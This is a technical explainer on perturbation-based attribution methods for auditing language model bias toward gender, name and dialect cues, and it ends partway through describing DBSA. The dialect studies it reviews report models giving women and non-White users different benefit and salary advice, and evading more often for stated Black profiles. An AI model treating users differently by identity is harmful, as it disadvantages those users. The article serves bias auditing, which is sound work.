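# Perturbation-Based Attribution for Language Model Answers to Prompts with Social Identity Cues

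## What it means to explain an answer by the words in the prompt

Perturbation-based attribution is a family of methods for finding out which parts of a prompt a language model's answer depends on. An analyst perturbs the prompt by deliberately removing or replacing some words, then runs the model again and compares the new answers with the old ones. After many such perturbations, the analyst calculates an attribution score for each word, which is a number for how much that word influenced the answer by a stated measure. These methods require only sending prompts and reading answers, so they work on black-box models, whose weights and internal values outsiders cannot see.

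An identity cue is a part of a prompt that signals a person's social group, such as a gender word, a name or dialect. A high score for the word "woman" in a request to assess a job applicant can be evidence of bias. Whether it is depends on what the analyst changed, how they measured the answer, and what they compared the result with.

### From a prompt to a distribution of answers

Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" becomes eight tokens, with "Krusty" split into "Kr" and "usty". *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "spending", which can break into "sp" and "ending". Because half a word is awkward to score, analysts often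 group tokens back into words or phrases.

The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. GPT-5's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens. In the Krusty Krab example, "No" is the most likely next token, with a probability of about 36% (a log probability of about −1.02). The system picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

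The probability of a whole answer is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. The probabilities of all possible answers to one prompt form the model's output distribution. Nobody can write out that distribution for free text, because a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10³¹ possible replies of just six tokens. For a yes-or-no question, the distribution has only two probabilities, which is why so many studies of bias use such questions.

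Sampling means picking tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.60 and "no" otherwise, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 48% of the time. If we change a word and compare a single answer from each prompt, any difference might be chance. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, therefore compare samples from the two output distributions.

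The temperature setting controls how random the sampling is. For a single-token answer, a temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At temperature 1, the 0.60 stays the same. At 0.5 it becomes 0.69, and as the temperature approaches zero it approaches 1, so the model almost always picks the most likely token. Low temperatures make answers repeatable but hide how close the alternatives were in probability.

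### What an outside user can see

Analysts who have a model's weights can use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the model's internal representation of each token. Most users of commercial models can't do this because the companies treat the weights as proprietary. Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, note that leading models such as GPT and Claude reach most people only through programming interfaces (APIs) that hide parameters and architecture. These users have only the prompt, the output text, and whatever settings and extra numbers the provider exposes.

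Providers now expose little. Log probabilities of the answer tokens would be the most useful addition, because with them an analyst can read off 0.60 from a single query. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* reports that GPT-5 and Claude return none, and that GPT-4 and Gemini return only those of the top few tokens. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) explicitly rules out both log probabilities and a custom temperature for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says to omit temperature and two related sampling settings. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only temperature a user may set for the preceding model. Google has also dropped support for temperature on its latest general-use Gemini models, although Google Cloud's programming reference includes an option for returning log probabilities.

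In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sampled answers to unchanged prompts at a temperature of 0.7 to see how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Nobody outside OpenAI can choose the temperature on GPT-6 Astra. An auditor of such a model has to accept the provider's sampling, ask the same question many times, and estimate a probability such as 0.60 by counting the answers.

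### From classifiers to generated text

The best-known attribution methods are older than chatbots and were designed for simpler programs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to explain classifiers, programs that sort an input into one of a fixed set of classes. The probability a classifier assigns to a class is a convenient number to explain. LIME deletes random selections of words from a document, records the probability each time, and fits a local surrogate, a simple model (usually linear) that imitates the classifier on variants of that document. The surrogate's weights are the attribution scores.

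One demonstration of LIME shows why this kind of explanation is useful. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" got 94% of held-out posts right. For one post, LIME identified "Posting", "Host" and "Re" as influential words, though none of them has anything to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the Atheism class. The classifier relied on quirks of its dataset, which could not be seen from its accuracy alone.

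A year later Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods all explain an output as a starting value plus a fixed contribution from each part of the input that is present. They proved that only one way of setting these contributions has three properties they considered desirable. It gives each part its Shapley value, which is the average effect of adding that part to the input, taken over all orders in which the parts could be added. They called the framework SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

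As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the proof that there is "only one way" starts from a value function that someone has already fixed, meaning a rule that assigns a number to every subset of the input's parts. The theorem does not determine which rule to use. With a classifier, the analyst at least knows to use the class probability as the output, and has only to decide what it means for a word to be absent.

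Generated text, such as three paragraphs of career advice, has no obvious output number to explain either. One option is to treat the model as a very large classifier and explain each output token separately. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the Krusty Krab question as an example, where eight input tokens and a six-token reply give 48 scores. That is a lot of scores for a short exchange, and none of them describes the reply as a whole.

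Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, tried several "scalarizers", functions that turn output text into a real number. When the model's probabilities are available, the number can be the average log probability of the original answer's tokens, recomputed under the altered prompt. When only text is available, it can be the similarity between the new answer and the original. These measures can differ because an altered prompt might yield the same advice in other words, which lowers the probability of the original wording but keeps the meaning close. The influence of a word on the answer therefore has no definite value until someone chooses which number represents the answer.

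### A score for one word

In the formal version that Miglani and colleagues give, an attribution method takes a function with a single number as output and one particular input, and returns one score for each part of that input. Many methods also need a baseline, which is whatever takes the place of a part when the analyst removes it. The simplest method is to remove one part, leave everything else alone and subtract:

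score of a word = output with the full prompt − output with that word removed

In an example with invented numbers, a model reads a short description of a job candidate and is asked whether to recommend them. The description may contain the word "woman", the word "engineer", both, or neither, and the output measured is the probability that the model recommends the candidate.

| Words in the description | Probability of recommending |
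| --- | --- |
| Neither word | 0.50 |
| "woman" only | 0.50 |
| "engineer" only | 0.70 |
| "woman" and "engineer" | 0.60 |

Deleting "woman" from the full prompt raises the probability of a recommendation from 0.60 to 0.70, so the word's deletion score is 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10. The score is negative because the word's presence lowered the probability. Deleting "engineer" instead lowers the probability to 0.50, so its score is 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10.

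These two scores add up to zero, yet the full description does better than the one with neither word, 0.60 against 0.50. The word "woman" has no effect on its own but lowers the result by 0.10 when "engineer" is also present. Miglani and colleagues warn that removing parts one at a time may fail to capture interactions like this. The score of −0.10 therefore describes the effect of "woman" in this prompt, not its effect in general.

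The score also depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose the table gives the probabilities at temperature 1. At 0.5, the probabilities with and without "woman" become 0.69 and 0.84, and the score grows in magnitude to −0.15. At a temperature near zero, the model recommends the engineer every time in both cases, and the score is 0. An analyst who tested only at temperature zero, to make the results repeatable, would report that gender made no difference.

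Measuring the effect also takes many queries if the provider returns only text. With 100 answers to each version of the prompt, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07, so a true effect of −0.10 could easily look like noise. Reducing the standard error to about 0.02 takes 1,000 answers to each version, or 2,000 queries for a single word in a single prompt.

### Identity cues and the questions people ask about them

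Identity cues enter prompts in quite different ways, and the same score can mean something harmless in one prompt and troubling in another.

Dehghani and colleagues compared "What is the meaning of life?" with versions that ended "from men's perspective" and "from women's perspective". Here the cue is part of the request. A model whose answer stayed the same after someone added "from women's perspective" would have ignored the question, so some influence from "women" is exactly what the user wants. (The content of the answer could still be a stereotype, but a score for influence would not reveal it.)

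If "You are a woman" comes before the original question, the sentence grammatically addresses the model and works as an instruction to play a role. How much influence is acceptable depends on the task that follows. A change of voice or viewpoint would be reasonable, but a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem would not be.

In the last kind of prompt, the only identity cue is a name. Rauba and colleagues show two requests for legal advice with each word shaded by its influence on the answer. The alleged crime matters most in one, while the answer to the other is sensitive to the person's name, which they call an undesired reliance because the name has no bearing on the advice. The user in such a prompt has not asked for an answer suited to a man or a woman. A name is also a less precise cue than a gender word, since it can suggest ethnicity, age or class along with gender.

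Miglani and colleagues measured how the parts of a prompt about Dave, a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, Florida, affected the hobbies a model predicted for him. "Dave" scored 0.47 for golfing and −0.45 for cooking, and "His" also scored positive for golfing and negative for cooking. They describe these associations as potentially biased. The city scored 1.08 for golfing, a larger effect than the name had.

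Results like these raise three separate questions, which people tend to confuse: which words influenced the answer, what would change if the person belonged to another group, and whether that change is unfair. In their survey of related work, Rauba and colleagues treat sensitivity to the words of a prompt, counterfactual fairness (how a prediction would change with a different sensitive attribute) and unintended bias as separate subjects with separate methods.

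In the hiring example, a gender cue can influence the answer even if the model treats women and men the same. The deletion score for "woman", −0.10, is the difference between a description that mentions "woman" and one that mentions no gender. To learn how the model treats women compared with men, the analyst needs an identity swap, which replaces one group's cue with another's and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. If "man" and "engineer" together also give 0.60, mentioning either gender lowers the value by 0.10, and the swap shows no difference. If they give 0.70, only "woman" lowers the value, so the model disadvantages women relative to men. The deletion score for "woman" is −0.10 in both cases, and the four values in the table are consistent with either.

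A clear result from a swap doesn't settle whether the model's answer is fair. Yang and colleagues say their test measures sensitivity but doesn't judge whether it is appropriate, because a model may sometimes have good reason to rely on demographic facts. A patient's sex affects whether pregnancy could explain her symptoms, so a diagnostic model would be worse if it ignored sex. It is much harder to think of a reason to count an engineer's sex against her. People make these judgments using what they know about medicine and hiring, and what they think applicants are owed.

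## How the prompt is altered

The hiring example treated a description without the word "woman" as one thing with one probability. In a real sentence there are several ways to take a word out, and they leave the model with different prompts. Consider this request:

"The applicant is a woman who has worked as an engineer for ten years. Should we interview this applicant?"

The table shows six common edits to the word "woman", again with invented probabilities. The model answers "yes" to the original prompt with probability 0.60, and each score is 0.60 minus the probability of "yes" after the edit.

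| Edit | Altered wording | Probability of "yes" | Score for "woman" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | "is a who has worked" | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Masking | "is a ___ who has worked" | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| Near neighbour | "is a lady who has worked" | 0.58 | +0.02 |
| Neutral word | "is a person who has worked" | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Antonym | "is a man who has worked" | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| Identity swap | "is a man who has worked" | 0.65 | −0.05 |

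### What each edit compares

Deletion removes the word and closes the gap. Masking replaces the word with a placeholder, so the sentence keeps its length and the input shows that something is missing. Researchers use both to estimate what the answer would be if the word were absent.

Rauba and colleagues replace words with near neighbours, which are words that people use in similar contexts. A program can find them by comparing the numbers a language model uses to represent each word. Replacing "woman" with "lady" tests how much the exact wording matters, because the applicant is still a woman. But people also use "woman" and "man" in similar contexts, so a program that picks neighbours automatically may pick "man", and the test would then measure the effect of changing the applicant's gender.

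Replacing "woman" with a neutral word such as "person" keeps the sentence intact and leaves the gender out. Replacing a word with its antonym reverses the meaning. ConceptX, a method based on Shapley values, can use either kind of replacement. For "woman", the antonym and the identity swap are both "man", so they give the same sentence. "Muslim" has no antonym, and an analyst could swap it for "Christian", "Hindu" or "atheist" and get a different score each time.

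Replacing "woman" with "person" shows that this applicant does 0.10 worse when her gender is mentioned than when it is left out. Replacing it with "man" shows that she does 0.05 worse than a man with the same experience. The deletion score alone would suggest that the word "woman" helps her. These results don't contradict each other, because each compares the original with a different prompt. An auditor comparing women with men needs the comparison with "man", while an applicant deciding whether to mention her gender needs the one with "person". The deletion score probably has no practical use here, because nobody submits an application with the noun missing.

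### The damage done by deletion

The deletion score came out positive because it mixes two effects:

0.60 − 0.50 = (0.60 − 0.70) + (0.70 − 0.50) = −0.10 + 0.20

The first bracket is the effect of saying "woman" instead of "person". The second compares two prompts that both leave out the applicant's gender, one of them grammatical and the other broken. That 0.20 is mostly the cost of the damage, and here it is large enough to reverse the sign of the score. (The split is only approximate, since "person" has associations of its own.)

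*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of removing "is" from "This movie is great", which leaves "This movie great". Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, meaning that they are unlike the model's training text. A model may behave erratically on them.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain why this matters even when the goal is to describe one particular model. They imagine a classifier that learned to judge the sentiment of single words. To score a word, an analyst replaces it with a mask, so every score depends on the classifier's prediction for a mask alone. The classifier never saw a lone mask in training, so that prediction comes largely from its random starting values and training settings. People who read the scores expect to learn what the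 model picked up from its data, but the scores also depend on these values and settings. The paper's remedy is to train the model on damaged inputs too, which users of a commercial model can't do. This training raised accuracy on such inputs by up to 22.9 percentage points.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often edits produce abnormal text. They altered movie-review sentences and counted a result as abnormal, or out-of-distribution, if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For a version of Google's small Gemma-2b model trained to follow instructions, deleting words made 20% to 81% of the texts abnormal, depending on which attribution method had chosen the words. Placeholders made 93% to nearly 100% abnormal, while fluent replacements written by a second language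 model made only 1% to 11% abnormal. Almost no texts were abnormal under any edit for a version of Gemma-2b trained specifically to classify these reviews, but chatbots are much more like the instruction-trained version.

These figures average over edits to between 10% and 50% of the words, so we can infer little from them about deleting just one. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found in *Double Trouble* that deleting a single word lowered the accuracy of older text classifiers by 1 to 5 points across three datasets. Deleting about half the words, as LIME does on average, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. The damage is therefore a much bigger problem for methods that remove many words at once than for those that remove one at a time.

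### The case for replacement

If deleting a word breaks the sentence, another word can be put in its place. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) proposed replacing each token with a range of plausible alternatives and averaging the results. BERT, a model that fills in missing words, suggests the alternatives, and likelier ones get more weight.

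Pham and colleagues found no evidence that replacing a word with a language model's predictions works better than deleting it. Replacement can also miss a word's influence when the surrounding text makes the word easy to predict, which is a serious problem for identity cues. In "hot air balloons", BERT assigns a 99.97% probability to "hot" as the first word. The procedure therefore replaces "hot" almost entirely with itself, and the score is close to zero whether or not the classifier relies on the word. The score stayed near zero even when the researchers randomized the classifier's final layer. The same would happen to "woman" in a prompt that later mentions her pregnancy, because the model would predict "woman" again. An auditor could then report that gender had no influence when the procedure had barely changed the gender cue.

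Pham and colleagues found that fluent replacement improved LIME, which removes many words at once, when they judged the scores by retraining classifiers without the top-ranked words. It did not make the scores agree better with the words human annotators marked. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried filling the gaps with BERT and saw no measurable gain over dropping the text.

The evidence that natural-sounding prompts give better scores is mixed, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) still criticizes perturbation methods for using baselines outside the training distribution. For identity cues, a better reason to choose replacements by hand is that a specific word, such as "person" or "man", fixes the comparison and lets readers see what it is. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that results depend on the type of edit, so attribution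 methods should be compared on the same edits.

### Tokens, words, phrases or sentences

The analyst also has to decide how much text to alter at once. Single tokens are usually too small. Miglani and colleagues point out that changing only "Palm" in "Palm Coast" gives a Florida city that doesn't exist, and the model's reaction to an invented city reveals little about the real one.

Names have the same problem, and it doesn't affect all groups equally. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) examined 5,748 American first names and found that White and male names are more often a single token. Deleting one token can therefore remove one person's whole name but leave a meaningless fragment of another's, so token scores for different groups would measure different operations. Analysts can avoid this by altering the whole name at once and giving it one score. Swapping one name for another may still change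 the number of tokens, which is one reason to compare the swap with a matched paraphrase, a rewording that changes about as many tokens but keeps the meaning. *Nichelle and Nancy* also found that differences in how models treat names from different demographic groups persisted strongly among names of equal token length, so token count doesn't fully explain them.

Altering larger units of text gives more repeatable results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared scores between models and found a median agreement of 0.168 for single-word deletions and 0.451 for whole-sentence deletions. The gap was just as wide between models whose output didn't vary from run to run, so random sampling doesn't explain it.

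A sentence is too large a unit to alter for most questions about identity. Deleting "The applicant is a woman who has worked as an engineer for ten years" removes her gender, profession and experience together, so a single score can't separate their effects. The best unit is usually the smallest piece of text that contains the whole identity cue, which may be one word, a full name, or a name and the pronouns that refer to it.

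### Captum's grouped features and baselines

Captum, an open-source library from Meta, lets users define such units by writing the prompt as a template with slots. In the example about Dave the lawyer, the slots hold his name, city, state, occupation and pronoun. Users can also give each slot a baseline value to replace the original. Miglani and colleagues use "Sarah", "Seattle", "WA", "doctor" and "Her".

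Changing one slot at a time can still produce strange prompts. If only the name changes, the prompt describes Sarah and then mentions "His personal interests", which seems to refer to someone else. If only the city changes, the prompt places Seattle in Florida. Captum therefore lets users group slots so that they change together and share one score. With the name and pronoun grouped, users can compare a prompt that is consistently about a man with one that is consistently about a woman.

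A single baseline name may not isolate gender, since "Dave" and "Sarah" may suggest other differences too. Captum can instead draw replacements from a list, such as common first names, and measure "Dave" against the average. This makes the score less dependent on one name, but if the list contains both men's and women's names, the score no longer compares a man with a woman. To test gender, the list should contain only women's names that resemble "Dave" in other respects.

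Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* lists five supported perturbation methods: removing one feature at a time, exact and sampled Shapley values, LIME, and KernelSHAP (a way of estimating Shapley values). By default they explain the log probability of the answer. LIME and KernelSHAP give scores only for the answer as a whole, while the others can also give scores for each of its tokens. Because Captum needs the model's probabilities, an auditor can't use it as supplied on models that return only text, such as GPT-6 Astra.

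### MExGen's search from sentences to words

Long prompts make word-by-word edits expensive. MExGen (Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models), the method that Monteiro Paes and colleagues developed, saves queries by starting with large units and splitting only the ones that seem to matter:

1. A language-parsing program divides the text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. The user can exclude parts that need no score, such as punctuation or fixed instructions.
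2. MExGen drops some of the large units, usually sentences, and runs the model on what is left.
3. It converts each new output into a number, such as its similarity to the original output, and uses these numbers to calculate a score for each unit.
4. It rescales the scores so that the lowest is −1 and the highest is +1. It then selects units that are above a chosen threshold and also among the top few.
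5. It splits the selected units into phrases or words, leaves the others whole, and scores this mixed set in the same way.

In one example, a model is asked where Beyoncé was born and given a two-sentence text about her. Without the second sentence, the model replies that the answer is not in the context, which has a similarity of only 0.01 to its original answer. MExGen then splits that sentence into pieces such as "Born", "and", "raised" and "in Houston". Without "and raised" and the phrase about her rise to fame, the model answers "She was born in Houston", which has a similarity of 0.4.

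Splitting only some sentences into words can greatly reduce the number of altered prompts. For a prompt with 20 sentences of 15 words each, dropping each word in turn requires 300 altered prompts. Dropping each sentence in turn requires 20. If two sentences are then split into words, dropping each of those 30 words and each of the other 18 sentences requires another 48, for a total of 68.

MExGen can miss the effect of an identity word because it scores words separately only in the sentences it splits. It splits the sentences with the highest scores, not those with scores furthest from zero. This makes sense when the score is a loss of similarity to the original answer. But if an auditor scored the probability of an interview instead, a sentence that strongly lowered that probability would rank last, and MExGen would leave it whole. Users can instead pick the units to split by hand, and an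 auditor should do so for every sentence with an identity cue.

The automated evaluation covered summarization and question answering about a text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-scoring text first, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how far the output moved from the original. A larger area under the resulting curve means that the text a method scored highest had more influence on the output. MExGen's best variant beat PartitionSHAP, an existing method for long texts, in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The gap was widest for Llama-3-8B answering questions, where MExGen scored 57.0 and PartitionSHAP scored 38.5. PartitionSHAP did better only for Flan-UL2 summarizing news, where it scored 33.2 and MExGen scored 32.1. The simplest variant, which drops one unit at a time, was usually close behind the best.

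MExGen also did better than asking models to rank the parts of the text themselves. With DeepSeek-V3, it scored 12.7 against 10.5 on one set of news articles and 14.1 against 13.5 on another. However, the test may favour MExGen because both remove text in the same way, and Pham and colleagues showed that deletion-based tests favour deletion-based methods.

In the human evaluation, 88 machine learning practitioners at a technology company compared highlighted texts. They saw scores based on the output's log probability and scores based on BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts without using the model's probabilities. More of them thought the BERTScore version explained the summary better (57% to 35%), and more preferred it (64% to 31%). This is encouraging for auditors who can see only text, but it measures whether the scores seem plausible, not whether they are right. Finer highlighting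 did less well, with 56% preferring a mix of sentences and phrases to sentences alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither evaluation tested identity cues.

### Dialect and writing style

All of these methods require the analyst to identify the text that carries the identity cue, but dialect is spread across spelling, grammar and word choice. If someone writes "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", deleting "Yo" leaves "I'ma" and "wif", and the model can still recognize the dialect. Every word might get a score near zero even if the dialect as a whole changes the answer. To test dialect, the analyst has to rewrite the entire passage and treat its style as one unit.

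Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, varied the wording of one instruction. They asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, each in one sentence. The control was a plain instruction in standard English. In three other versions, also in standard English, the user stated an identity. One version used "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", and the other two replaced "Black" with "White" or "Singaporean". The last two versions gave no identity but put the instruction in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The two models gave about 26,600 responses in total.

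Qwen never refused, so the refusal results come from Gemma alone. After adjusting for prompt difficulty, the "Black" profile raised the chance of refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with the "White" one. The gap between AAVE and the standard English control was only 0.6 points. Nearly all of the 1,743 refusals were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt, and only 38 were outright refusals.

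Haq and Saldías counted 630 evasions for the "Black" profile, 116 for AAVE, 95 for the plain control and 16 for Singlish. The "White" and "Singaporean" profiles accounted for the remaining 848. They call the result a "dialect jailbreak", but that description doesn't seem to fit AAVE, because only Singlish produced fewer evasions than the control. The big difference is between prompts with a stated profile and prompts without one, although the profiles also added a job title, which the plain control lacked.

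The differences in content were small. Answers for the "Black" profile were less similar to Wikipedia's wording than answers for the "White" profile, by 0.008 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Answers to the Singlish prompt showed more negative regard for the people they described than answers to the control, by 0.016 on a similar scale. One artificial sentence represented each dialect, so another sentence in the same dialect might give different results.

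In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) instead added the same set of questions to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and chatbots. The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries, and the right answer never depended on who was asking. Llama3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered them. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers recorded the probability of each answer and tested whether it varied with the person's demographic group.

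The models' answers often changed with the user's race or gender. In some of the five areas, answers to more than half the questions differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men. Both models were less likely to tell women that they qualified for government benefits, and both recommended lower salaries to most non-White groups than to White users, although the largest average difference was only slightly over $400. Some results went in the opposite direction. For example, most non-White groups were more likely than White users to be advised to see a doctor for the same symptoms.

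The headline figure needs careful interpretation because thousands of conversations per question can make even a tiny shift in probability statistically significant. The researchers also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was most uncertain, where a small influence is most likely to show.

The study's design also doesn't fully support its title. People from different groups may talk about different things as well as in different ways, and Kearney and colleagues acknowledge that some users may have stated their identity outright. The statistical analysis adjusts for the type of conversation, but not for everything people said in it. To attribute the differences to style, someone would have to rewrite each conversation in another style without changing its content.

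## How the change in the answer is measured

After altering a prompt, the analyst needs to measure how much the answer changed. One measure is the flip rate, the share of prompts for which an edit changes the model's decision. Suppose that replacing "man" with "woman" in a job application lowers the probability that a model answers "yes" to an interview from 0.95 to 0.85. The flip rate is zero because "yes" is still the more likely answer, even though the probability of a "no" has tripled from 0.05 to 0.15. Yang and colleagues use the drop from 0.95 to 0.85 to illustrate this weakness of the flip rate.

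### When the model's probabilities are available

One option is to fix an answer, usually the one the model gave to the original prompt, and calculate its log-probability under both prompts. For an answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, this is a sum:

log P(answer | prompt) = log P(y₁ | prompt) + log P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | prompt, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

In the example, the log-probability of "yes" falls from −0.05 to −0.16, a change of 0.11, while that of "no" rises from −3.00 to −1.90, a change of 1.10. The same edit looks ten times as large if the analyst measures the change on the unlikely answer, so the analyst has to state which answer was used.

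Other measures compare the whole output distributions. Below, P is the distribution for the original prompt, Q is the distribution for the altered one, and the sums run over all possible answers a:

total variation = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)]

Jensen-Shannon = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

Total variation is the largest difference between the two prompts in the probability of any answer or group of answers. In the example it is ½ (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10.

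The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log ratio of each answer's original probability to its new one, weighted by the original probabilities. Using natural logarithms, the example gives 0.95 × log(0.95/0.85) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.15), or about 0.051 nats. KL has no upper limit, and swapping the two prompts changes its value.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average. It is about 0.014 nats here, and can never exceed 0.693.

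| Probability of "yes" | Decision flips? | Total variation | KL (nats) | Jensen-Shannon (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 to 0.85 | No | 0.10 | 0.051 | 0.014 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | No | 0.10 | 0.070 | 0.014 |
| 0.55 to 0.45 | Yes | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.005 |

Only the change in the bottom row flips the decision, yet that row has the smallest KL and Jensen-Shannon values, because both measures give extra weight to changes near 0 or 1. Total variation is easier to interpret if the auditor wants to know how many more applicants would miss out on an interview, because it is 10 in every 100 in both the top and bottom rows.

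All these measures require probabilities that few leading models still provide. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, could still get them from GPT-5.4 but found that Google had withdrawn them from Gemini by version 3.1 Pro. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested the model endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned log-probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

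An answer can begin with several different tokens, such as "yes" with and without a leading space, so *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) adds their probabilities together. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the log-probabilities fluctuated between identical requests, so it is worth averaging the values from several requests.

### Sampling noise

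When an analyst estimates the probability of "yes" by counting answers, chance alone can produce a distance between two prompts. Distances can't be negative, so these random differences don't average out to zero. If the true probability of "yes" is 0.90 under both prompts and the analyst samples 100 answers to each, the measured total variation will average about 0.03, even though the true value is zero. To interpret a measured distance, the analyst therefore needs to know how large it tends to be when the true probability is the same under both prompts.

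This noise can be as large as the effects that auditors look for. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had two OpenAI models score 572 CVs and shortlisted the top five for each job. They repeated this seven times without changing anything, and compared each run's shortlist with one based on the average scores. On average, a single run of GPT-6 Luna left out 29.6% of the candidates on the average-score shortlist, and a run of GPT-6.1 Sol left out 18.3%.

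The demographic test then added a gender, ethnicity or region of origin to a CV, or a name that suggested one. Depending on the edit, between 24.5% and 50.0% of Luna's shortlisted candidates dropped off the shortlist, and between 3.7% and 14.8% of Sol's. Without the repeated runs for comparison, Luna's figures would look like evidence of severe discrimination. The comparison is rough because the repeated runs re-scored every CV, while the demographic test re-scored only the edited one. That may be why Sol's shortlists changed less after the edits than after a rerun with no edits.

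The same study shows how noise can hide an effect. JEV, a specialized model whose scores barely change between runs, scored CVs marked "female" 0.12 points out of 100 higher than those marked "male", a statistically significant difference. GPT-6 Luna's difference was larger, at 0.33 points, but not significant.

### When the model returns only text

Counting works for "yes" and "no", but longer answers can give the same advice in different words. The usual solution is a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes for a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Analysts compare two embeddings u and v by the angle between them:

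cosine similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A value of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. Subtracting the similarity from 1 turns it into a distance.

Word Mover's Distance compares the embeddings of individual words instead. It is the least total movement needed to turn the words of one answer into the words of the other, with each word weighted by its share of the text. gSMILE uses a closely related measure, the Wasserstein distance.

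These measures compare one answer with another, and the analyst has many sampled answers to each prompt. Energy distance compares the two sets:

energy distance = 2 × (average distance between the sets) − (average distance within the original set) − (average distance within the altered set)

Subtracting the distances within each set removes the ordinary variation between answers to the same prompt. Suppose every "yes" answer is at a distance of 0.2 from every "no" answer, and answers with the same verdict are at a distance of zero. The energy distance is then 2 × 0.2 × (difference in the probability of "yes")². Because the difference is squared, small shifts produce very small scores. A fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85 gives 0.004, while a fall of 50 percentage points gives 0.10.

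All of these measures have difficulty with long answers. Two 300-word assessments of an applicant might be identical until the last sentence, where one recommends an interview and the other advises against it. Their embeddings will probably be very similar. Some embedding models also cut off everything after the first few hundred tokens, so they would not process the recommendation. In Word Mover's Distance, one changed word out of 300 counts for only 1/300 of the distance between the old and new words. The measure also does not account for word order, so the distance between "Interview Maria, not David" and "Interview David, not Maria" is zero. Energy distance has the same faults as whichever distance it uses.

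Having the model's probabilities doesn't solve this. If an edit lowers the probability of the decisive token from 0.95 to 0.05 but doesn't change the probabilities of the other 399 tokens, the average log-probability per token falls by only 0.007. The total falls by 2.94, but in a long answer many trivial changes in wording can add up to the same amount. KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence work well for a one-token verdict, but nobody can list every possible 300-word assessment to calculate them.

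*Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) presents TreeTracer, a tool that compares answers as trees instead of reducing them to one number. It puts different names into a prompt such as "She decided to work as", samples hundreds of continuations and merges them into trees. Analysts can see where the continuations for men's and women's names diverge, and how likely a word from one tree would be in the other. TreeTracer cuts each continuation off at the end of its first sentence, so it would miss a verdict at the end of a long assessment. For such answers it is simpler to extract the decision from each one and analyse it separately.

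### Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis

Rauba and colleagues combine repeated sampling, embeddings and energy distance in Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), which scores every word in a prompt using only the text of the answers:

1. Sample a set of answers to the original prompt. The published code takes 40 by default, and the experiments used a temperature of 1 and a limit of 256 tokens.
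2. Replace one word with a near neighbour and sample a new set of answers. Repeat this for several neighbours. In the experiments GPT-4 suggested them, for example "accused", "respondent" and "litigant" for "defendant".
3. Compute an embedding for each answer.
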